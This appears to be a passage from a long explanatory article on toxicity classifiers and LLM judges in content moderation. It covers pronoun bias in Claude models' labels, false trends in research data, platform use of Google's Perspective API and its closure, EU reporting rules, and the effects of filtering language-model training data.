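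The best LLMs outperformed Perspective on the game fans' posts. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 0.82 on Weibo, against Perspective's 0.45, and GPT-4o mini had 0.78 on Reddit, against Perspective's 0.30. Some of an LLM's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Mishra and Chatterjee blamed the labels for 46 of GPT-3.5's 106 errors. Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

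### The word "you"

An LLM's mistakes can follow a pattern in the conversation. Yue and Vance asked whether LLMs would reproduce what human labels show about toxicity in reply threads. They rebuilt threads containing 1.25 million news comments from the Civil Comments data. The first comment in a thread has a depth of 0, a reply to it has a depth of 1, and so on.

Yue and Vance gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the question and definitions that the crowd workers had used, and counted answers of "toxic" or "very toxic" as flags. Haiku flagged 22% of the comments, while 7.6% were called toxic by at least half of the raters. The next table shows how often different judges flagged comments that the raters considered non-toxic. Yue and Vance set Detoxify's threshold so that it flagged as many comments overall as the raters did. In the table, "you" includes related words such as "your".

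| Judge | Comments without "you" | Comments with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". The pattern was similar among comments of similar length, so it didn't arise only because longer comments contain more pronouns and more insults.

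People address each other more often as a thread gets deeper. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those at the start of a thread contain "you" or a related word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. Toxicity therefore rises by 0.93 percentage points per level according to Haiku's labels, whereas it falls by 0.12 points according to the human labels. A researcher using Haiku would conclude that discussions become more hostile as they continue.

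To test whether the pronoun was the cause, Yue and Vance rewrote "you" as "they" or "them" in 24,116 comments. This cut Haiku's error, the gap between its slope and the human one, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. When they compared only comments from the same thread, the error disappeared. Replacing "they" with "you" in harmless replies at least two levels deep raised the share Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

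The evidence supports a bias towards the pronoun "you" more than it supports the idea that Haiku noticed rudeness the raters missed, even if some individual flags are reasonable. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater called toxic but many readers would consider an insult. It stopped flagging the comment when "you" became "they", although the sentence still insults someone. Raters who had seen the previous comment found no rise with depth either. However, no person relabelled the rewritten comments, so the rewriting may have made some of them milder.

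Showing Haiku the comment being replied to increased its error among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. When Yue and Vance rewrote both comments in exchanges where either used "you", they removed only 25% of the error there, so something else in the exchanges also contributed to it. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the error by 0.26 points, and letting it reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83.

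The other models had the same bias to different degrees. Yue and Vance tested five open LLMs, each set to flag as many comments as the raters did. All five flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of "you" at least three times as often as those with none. The error in the slope was only 0.18 to 0.26 points for four of them and indistinguishable from zero for Google's Gemma 3. Haiku's error also fell to 0.39 when it rated comments from 0 to 100 and the researchers flagged only the top 7.5%, so a stricter threshold reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

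On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing the word "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than those without it, even when the prompt asked about the kind of abuse each dataset labels. This difference did not appear in conversations between people and chatbots. All the data were in English, and the only commercial LLMs in the study were Claude models.

### How good agreement hides a false trend

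Yue and Vance give an example with seven equally common depths, from 0 to 6. At every depth, 10% of comments are toxic. An automatic judge finds 80% of the toxic comments, but it also flags some harmless ones. The share of harmless comments it flags rises by one percentage point per level, from 5% at depth 0 to 11% at depth 6. The table shows the results as shares of all comments at a given depth.

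| Depth | Toxic | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 8% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 10% | 8% | 9.9% | 17.9% |

Harmless comments make up 90% of each row, so a one-point increase in the false-positive rate raises the share of comments flagged by 0.9 percentage points. Toxicity therefore seems to rise by 0.9 points per level, although it is constant.

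The judge's kappa is 0.58, higher than that of a single rater on Civil Comments. A second judge that flagged 8% of harmless comments at every depth would have the same total numbers of correct and wrong flags, and so the same kappa. But it would flag 15.2% of comments at every depth, with no rise. Overall agreement can't distinguish the two judges because it doesn't depend on where the mistakes occur.

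Even a judge with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged the right number of news comments could produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. In one comparison of real models, Haiku's ratings agreed with the raters better than Gemma's judgements did (0.31 to 0.26), but Haiku's ratings showed a rise, while Gemma's judgements and the raters' showed a fall.

The usual correction for a classifier's average error rates makes the false trend steeper. It divides the slope by recall minus the false-positive rate, so the example's slope of 0.9 becomes 0.9 / (0.80 − 0.08), or 1.25 points per level. For Haiku on the news comments, it raises the slope from 0.93 to 2.02. The correction for prevalence in the previous section has the same weakness if researchers apply one average false-positive rate to groups whose false-positive rates differ.

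Comparisons of toxicity between sites can also be wrong. Human labels showed a clear difference in the share of toxic comments for 74 pairs of news sites. Haiku reversed the order of 16 pairs, while a version of Detoxify trained on labels from the same dataset reversed one.

Researchers can detect the problem by measuring the false-positive rate separately at each depth or site. Yue and Vance also propose a method, Threadsafe, that combines automatic predictions with a sample of human labels. It is more likely to sample comments that affect the result most and are hardest to predict, and it records each comment's chance of selection. If a comment had a 1 in 20 chance, the difference between its human label and its prediction counts 20 times. On average, these corrections cancel the prediction errors for the whole collection, whatever pattern the errors follow. In simulations, about 1,000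 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 could not distinguish the slight fall in the raters' labels from no change.

### Predicting a group's opinion

Researchers can ask an LLM how many people in a group would find a comment toxic, rather than whether the comment is toxic. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, did this for 120 comments and three groups in the United States: women, men and non-binary people. At least 50 members of each group had judged each comment for themselves. The researchers compared each group's average judgment with predictions by LLMs and other people.

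They measured accuracy by the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the estimates and the group's true average. For the average of k estimates, it is

error = bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k.

Bias is the estimates' systematic error, V is how much a single estimate varies, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

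Suppose that 40% of women would call a comment toxic. A randomly chosen woman's answer, coded as 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic, estimates that share without systematic error but has a high variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Averaging four women's answers reduces the expected squared error to 0.24 / 4 = 0.06. An LLM that predicts 65% is wrong by 25 points, which gives a squared error of 0.0625, so this rather poor prediction is about as accurate as the average of four women's answers.

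Amin and colleagues found a similar result. One LLM prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own answers. It was also more accurate than one person's prediction, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many members would object. Asking the same LLM again helped little, because its answers barely changed.

This is a strong argument for using an LLM when the alternative is three annotators per comment, as in several of the datasets described earlier. The argument is much weaker when the alternative is a large panel, because collecting more answers from an LLM doesn't reduce its bias. The test also used only 120 comments and averaged the errors over all of them, so it could miss a pattern like the one with "you".

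Reasoning mode sometimes made a model's predictions worse. Amin and colleagues suggest that the model then applies a general standard of toxicity instead of estimating how people would respond. This may also be why longer reasoning increased Haiku's error, although Yue and Vance did not test this. Amin and colleagues still recommend human annotators for small or very specific groups, and for cases where the people affected should have a say.

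### Prompts, versions and cost

Small changes to a prompt can alter the results. Mishra and Chatterjee tried three prompts at three temperature settings, which control how random an LLM's answers are. F1 scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.64. At the lowest temperature, a plain yes-or-no question scored 0.64, while a four-level question with Jigsaw's definitions scored 0.48. The researchers counted the answer "slightly toxic or hard to say" as toxic, which probably explains some of the drop.

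*The Gray Area* (2026) reports results for eleven prompts about whether to remove Reddit comments. The standard deviation of macro F1 across prompts was 0.073 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.032 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to prompt wording, but a team still needs to choose a prompt using one set of labelled comments and test it on another.

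The model behind a service can also change. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users a way to keep using an old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing LLMs, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Companies that sell access to LLMs can update or withdraw them too. A researcher can avoid this by saving a copy of an open model, along with the prompt and settings, though repeated runs may still differ slightly. When Yue and Vance labelled the same comments with Haiku a second time, 2.4% of its flags changed.

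Perspective was free and answered in about a tenth of a second, while LLMs usually cost more to run than small classifiers. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, compared two LLMs that rated toxicity from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano did better against human ratings, but the study used Google's Gemma3-4B because GPT-4.1-nano cost nearly ten times as much. A site could reduce the cost by using an LLM only for comments whose scores from a small classifier are uncertain, but it would then miss any toxic comment that the classifier confidently scored low.

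## What happens when platforms and researchers act on the scores?

The classifier that Wulczyn and colleagues built for Wikipedia found 63% of personal attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. The table applies these rates to 100,000 comments on two sites, one where 1% of comments are toxic and one where 0.1% are.

| Prevalence | Toxic comments flagged | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Precision |
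|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 370 | 337 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 63 | 37 | 340 | 16% |

Precision again falls as toxic comments become rarer. If the second site deleted every flagged comment, it would delete more than five harmless comments for each toxic one. A classifier this imprecise is poorly suited to automatic deletion, but it can still be very useful if moderators read the flagged comments before deciding. They would find 63 toxic comments by reading 403, whereas they would have to read about 63,000 random comments to find as many.

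### What a score of 0.9 means on a real site

Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose the adjustment worked perfectly and the collection had 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments. If 100 comments scored about 0.9, 90 of them would be toxic and 10 harmless, which is 9% of all the toxic comments and 1% of all the harmless ones.

On a site with 1,000 toxic and 99,000 harmless comments, the same rates give 90 toxic comments and 990 harmless ones with a score of about 0.9. Only 90 of these 1,080 comments, or 8%, are toxic. In general, for a score s and a prevalence π, the chance that a comment is toxic is

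sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

| Score | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |

These figures are for comments that score close to the stated value. A threshold of 0.9 also flags comments that score 0.99, so its precision at 1% prevalence would be higher than 8%. The formula also assumes that toxic and harmless comments on the site resemble those in Jigsaw's collection, which may not be true. The formula shows why a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of toxicity, but it can't replace a check on the site's own comments. If moderators read 200 randomly chosen flagged comments and find 160 toxic, the precision is about 80%, give or take 6 percentage points.

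### Review queues at newspapers

The New York Times is the best-known newspaper to have used Perspective. In 2017 its 14 moderators had to read around 12,000 comments a day (Fortune, 2017), or more than 850 each, so the paper could allow comments on only about 10% of its articles. That June it introduced Moderator, a review tool it had developed with Jigsaw, and opened comments on about 25% of them. It hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year (CNN, 2017).

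Moderator drew on the newspaper's own decisions as well as general judgements of toxicity. Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day* explains that its training data included 16 million comments that the newspaper's staff had approved or rejected over ten years. The tool ranks comments for the moderators and approves those most likely to pass a manual review. Automatic approval suits a site where most comments are harmless, because a mistaken approval lets through a comment that moderators would have rejected but doesn't silence anyone.

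By May 2018 the *New York Times* had tripled the number of articles open to comments, according to a post on Google's blog (Adams, 2018). Tripling from 10% would bring the share to about 30%, well short of the 80% target. In a Jigsaw press release (2021), the paper's community editor described an increase of "about a third", much smaller than a tripling. She may have been comparing with a later date, or have meant an increase to about a third of articles, which would match the blog post.

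The same release reports that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, cut human moderation by 60% and saved at least two hours a day. It doesn't report how many toxic comments got through before and after the change. Having moderators read fewer comments saves time however accurate the classifier is, so these figures alone don't show that it worked well.

### Warnings before posting

Other sites use the score to ask writers to reconsider. Discourse's *Google Perspective API* describes a plug-in for Discourse, a program that runs online forums. It suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for warning a writer and 0.9 for sending a published post to moderators. The lower threshold for warnings makes sense because a mistaken warning does little harm. With the default settings, the plug-in flags a friendly "I love you man" that includes a swear word. Administrators can avoid this by switching to Perspective's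 "severe toxicity" score.

Jigsaw reports that in a controlled study by Coral and the newspaper company McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after a warning. Editing a comment does not necessarily make it milder. In a separate study by OpenWeb, another comment platform, 44.7% of the people who edited their comments removed or replaced offensive words and 7.6% rewrote the whole comment. The release on that study does not describe what the other 48% did.

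The best evidence on warnings comes from a randomised trial at Twitter, which used the company's own classifier instead of Perspective. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the trial, which ran for six weeks in 2021 and included 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply in English. Half saw a prompt before posting such a reply that let them edit it, delete it or post it anyway. Annotators had earlier reviewed a sample of replies that would trigger the prompt and judged 95% of them toxic, so few prompts were mistaken by that standard.

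Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the whole trial, the group that saw prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group (5.8 per user instead of 6.2). The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts do not seem to have discouraged people from replying. The prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later and received fewer offensive replies.

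The overall drop is much smaller than the 31% of replies that users revised or cancelled. One reason is that users saw only about two prompts each, partly because Twitter limited each user to two a day. Revised replies could also still be offensive. Users became more likely to ignore the prompt as they saw it more often, so a permanent feature might have a smaller effect than a six-week trial. The classifier that triggered the prompts also measured the results, so an insult disguised well enough to evade it would have counted as an improvement.

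### Automatic deletion

Randomised trials of deletion are harder to justify, since the control group's abusive comments would stay online. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used Facebook's thresholds instead. Facebook hides a comment if its score passes one threshold, and deletes it and warns the writer if the score passes a higher one. Comments just below and just above a threshold are nearly alike, but Facebook treats them differently, so comparing what happens after each is close to a randomised experiment.

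The comparison needs to be corrected because Facebook deletes some comments below the threshold, for example after users report them, and leaves up some above it. Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 80%, and the threads then have 0.03 fewer rule-breaking comments on average. Crossing the threshold changes whether a comment is deleted in only 60% of cases, so the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.03 / 0.6, or 0.05 fewer rule-breaking comments per thread.

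Horta Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments by adults in the United States from the summer of 2022. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the thread. In longer threads the effect was not statistically significant. After Facebook deleted people's comments, they posted less for a while and then returned to normal, but they still broke the rules less often. Hiding comments had no significant effect, perhaps because Facebook did not warn the writers.

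The results support the idea that one hostile comment can provoke others, which Wulczyn and colleagues could only suggest from the clustering of attacks on Wikipedia. But the classifier targeted violence and incitement, so deleting merely rude comments might have a different effect. The method also doesn't measure the effect of deleting comments that score far above the threshold. The study counted rule-breaking by the comments Facebook hid or deleted, so it misses people who learned to avoid the classifier.

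Measured effects elsewhere are mixed. The gaming platform FACEIT used Perspective's scores to warn or ban players and saw toxic messages fall by 20%, according to Jigsaw, but the company reported no comparison group. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried persuasion instead. They invited Reddit users to talk with an AI chatbot after moderators had removed their toxic comments. Some of the 893 participants expressed remorse, but their toxic behaviour over the next month did not differ significantly from that of a control group, so what people say about their behaviour is weak evidence that a moderation tool works.

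### What platforms must report in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to report publicly on their automated moderation. Providers have had to report at least once a year since 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission. The largest platforms, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. The reports must describe any automated tools and their purpose, and include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small firms are exempt unless they run one of the largest platforms, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Many newspapers' comment sections and hobby forums may therefore be exempt.

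The DSA does not define accuracy, which usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. This is a poor measure when violations are rare. At 1% prevalence, the classifier at the start of this section judges 99.3% of comments correctly, compared with 99.0% for a program that flags nothing. At 0.1% prevalence, the program that flags nothing is more accurate than the classifier, at 99.9% compared with 99.6%.

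In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead. They connect each measure to a right that EU law protects, since low precision means a platform is removing permitted speech and low recall means it is leaving up content that may discriminate against people. A platform could easily improve one measure by worsening the other, so reporting only one is of little use.

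Recall takes the most labels to measure, because a random sample contains few violations. Wei and colleagues show in simulations that grouping comments by score and sampling from each group gives a good estimate with fewer labels. The platform must still decide what counts as a violation, since the DSA covers both illegal content and breaches of a platform's own rules.

Since then, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has introduced common templates for the reports. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* says that platforms must report the share of decisions they made with full or partial automation, indicators of accuracy and the number of human moderators. Common templates make platforms easier to compare, but platforms can still differ in their rules and in what they count as a correct decision.

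Users also have a right to a statement of reasons when a platform removes or restricts their posts, and these statements go into a public database, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that if a platform starts removing more innocent posts, we would expect more appeals and more successful ones. But appeals reveal only the wrongful removals that people contest, and they don't show how much abuse the platform missed.

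Outsiders also need a way to verify the numbers. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and counts mandatory independent audits among the DSA's most important innovations. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was already calling for highly transparent automated moderation in 2020, as platforms rapidly adopted it during the pandemic.

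### The growth and closure of Perspective

Jigsaw and Google launched Perspective in February 2017. That year, Germany passed a law that required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and Hartmann and colleagues list this pressure among the reasons for Perspective's rapid spread. Four years later, the service was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw. Its users included *El País* and *Le Monde*. It worked in six languages at the time and eventually supported 18.

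Jigsaw had announced the closure of Perspective API by 8 January 2026. On that day, qixils (2026) copied the company's email to users into *Add Perspective API*, a proposal for a public list of discontinued Google products. New users could apply until February, and the service is to remain active until 31 December 2026. It was still scoring text in late August, when Hartmann and colleagues finished collecting scores for their archive.

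Jigsaw says in its notice that AI has become more capable, so there is "less demand for a standalone tool", and that it wants to work on other problems. The first reason is plausible, since LLMs can now do similar work, but the notice includes no usage figures. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. On Discourse's forum, staff recommend an LLM-based feature that administrators can adapt to their own community. A site that switches has to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.9 from one system may correspond to 0.6 from another.

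A newspaper needs a tool that works next year. Researchers face a harder problem because they may also need to reproduce a score from five years ago.

### Scores as research data

Many researchers used Perspective as a ready-made measure, but its scores did not always measure what they were studying. Among the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, some set out to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, then used the toxicity score without mentioning the difference. Researchers also turned scores into yes-or-no labels using thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting or justifying the threshold. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation omits, so studies of long posts may have measured only their openings.

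Unannounced updates to Perspective made results from different years hard to compare. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested this on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's score range. The dataset splits each sentence in two so that a language model can continue the first half.

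The published scores date from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023, only about 5,200 full sentences were still in the top quarter. The same test produced the 49% fall in toxic openings mentioned earlier, although the paper's table shows a fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46%. The new scores may well have been more accurate, but a researcher who compared them with the old ones would have seen an apparent improvement even though the text had not changed.

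The updates also changed the order of models in HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models. HELM gave each model openings from RealToxicityPrompts and used Perspective to count toxic continuations. HELM scored each model only once, when the model was added, so the figures came from different versions of Perspective. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations, 13 models had a different share of toxic text, and 24 had a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' shares were so close that their exact ranks meant little even before the update.

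Old scores can also give a new method an unfair advantage. A team testing a new way to make language models less toxic might score its own results with the latest version of Perspective but copy its rivals' results from earlier papers. If the latest version generally gives lower scores, the new method looks better than it is. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from one recent method, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time, which will be impossible with Perspective after 31 December.

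### One tool to filter and grade language models

Developers of language models use toxicity scores before training, when they can remove high-scoring documents from the training text, and after training, when they can score what the model writes. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used Perspective to grade their models' output or reduce harmful training data, according to an interview with Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*.

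Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested what happens when Perspective is used both to filter a model's training data and to score its output. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on a large collection of web pages. They then trained it again on versions of the collection without the documents above a given Perspective score. Each model generated 25 continuations of each opening in RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns of the table give the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5.

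| Highest score allowed in training | Documents kept | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering lowered the models' Perspective scores, and human raters agreed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text on average. But after the strongest measures, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Reducing such scores further might only have taught the model to avoid the word.

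Filtering also raised the models' loss on ordinary text, meaning they became worse at predicting what comes next. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.9 on those it scored as most toxic. The filtered model's overall loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Loss rose more for tweets in African American English (AAE), the dialect which classifiers tend to rate as more toxic than it is, than for tweets in white-aligned English. It also rose more for text about women than about men, and for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans.

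Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with other methods. They used the Civil Comments labels to steer GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, away from toxic text. They measured the cost in perplexity, which is

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. For comparison, the loss increases of 0.17 and 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues found multiply perplexity by about 1.2 and 2.5. All the methods made GPT-2 more likely to go off topic when Xu and colleagues asked it to continue tweets in AAE.

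These results show how using one tool both to filter training data and to grade the model can hide the tool's mistakes. If Perspective gives "I am a gay man" a high score, the filter removes documents with such sentences, and the model learns to write fewer of them. Perspective then gives the model a better grade, partly because the model avoids a harmless subject. Welbl and colleagues discovered this loss, which Perspective's scores don't measure, because they also used human raters and tested how well the models predicted text about different groups. In one experiment they filtered the model's output with a separate classifier so that the filter would be independent of the grader. But they had trained that classifier on Civil Comments, whose labelling Jigsaw had also arranged, so the filter and Perspective may share some biases.

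The dialect results also show that Perspective's scores can mislead. After strict filtering, Perspective flagged a toxic continuation for 22% of the openings in AAE and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found similarly low toxicity in the continuations for both dialects, though they judged only 100 samples for each. Vasserman acknowledged in the interview that developers can easily filter too much. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so they don't show how large the harm is in today's LLMs.

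### The case for Perspective

Jigsaw gave Perspective's critics unusually good evidence by publishing papers, datasets and guidance on thresholds. It also reported Perspective's bias against identity terms and then ran a public contest to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers. They warn that the amount of criticism does not prove Perspective was worse than its competitors, since outsiders cannot examine a closed service in the same detail.

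Perspective also had practical advantages. It was free and fast, and needed no preparation of the text. On random tweets, it ranked hateful posts better than open classifiers in most of the languages that Tonneau and colleagues tested. A small research team in 2019 could hardly have built anything better, and could not have paid annotators to label millions of comments. Perspective was a reasonable choice for a team that scored all its text at the same time and checked a sample by hand. Problems arose when teams skipped the check, or compared scores across years, topics or dialects as if the errors were the same.

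### Successors and the archive

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement. The technical ones include fixed version numbers, a clear statement of what the tool measures, separate test results for each language, scores that reflect how far people disagree, and the ability to take account of who is speaking to whom. The others concern who runs the tool. It should be independent of the systems it grades, open to outside audits, and funded by several institutions so that it survives if one leaves.

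They find that no existing classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a well-defined account of what it measures. Their main alternatives fail in different ways:

| Tool | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open, so users can keep a fixed copy | Inherits Jigsaw's labels and covers only seven languages |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free to use | Fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
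| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open, and users can supply their own definition | Results depend on a prompt that researchers may not record |

The drawbacks of the open tools are easier to manage in research, where a team can save the model and publish its prompt. The team still needs human labels from its own data to check whether the scores are valid for a new purpose. A shared replacement would need long-term funding, but Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate how much. Giving it more context would also mean storing more personal information about writers and their targets. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and annotation guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. As a precedent, they cite Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that Meta started and handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

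Meanwhile, Hartmann and colleagues have archived some of Perspective's scores. Between May and August 2026, they sent it 77 datasets and obtained scores for about 5.9 million texts, 96% of the total. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, the archive contains six scores (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat) and the time of the request. It does not include the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

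Sites and researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same comments. They could find which threshold on the new classifier flags as many comments as 0.9 did on Perspective, then check that threshold on their own data. Researchers can also study Perspective's biases after the service has closed. However, about a third of the records come from Civil Comments, and the posts from a 2024 social media study will usually not be among the rest. The archive preserves only the scores from 2026, so if a 2019 paper reported a surprising rise in toxicity and its scores were not saved, nobody can check whether the comments or the classifier had changed.
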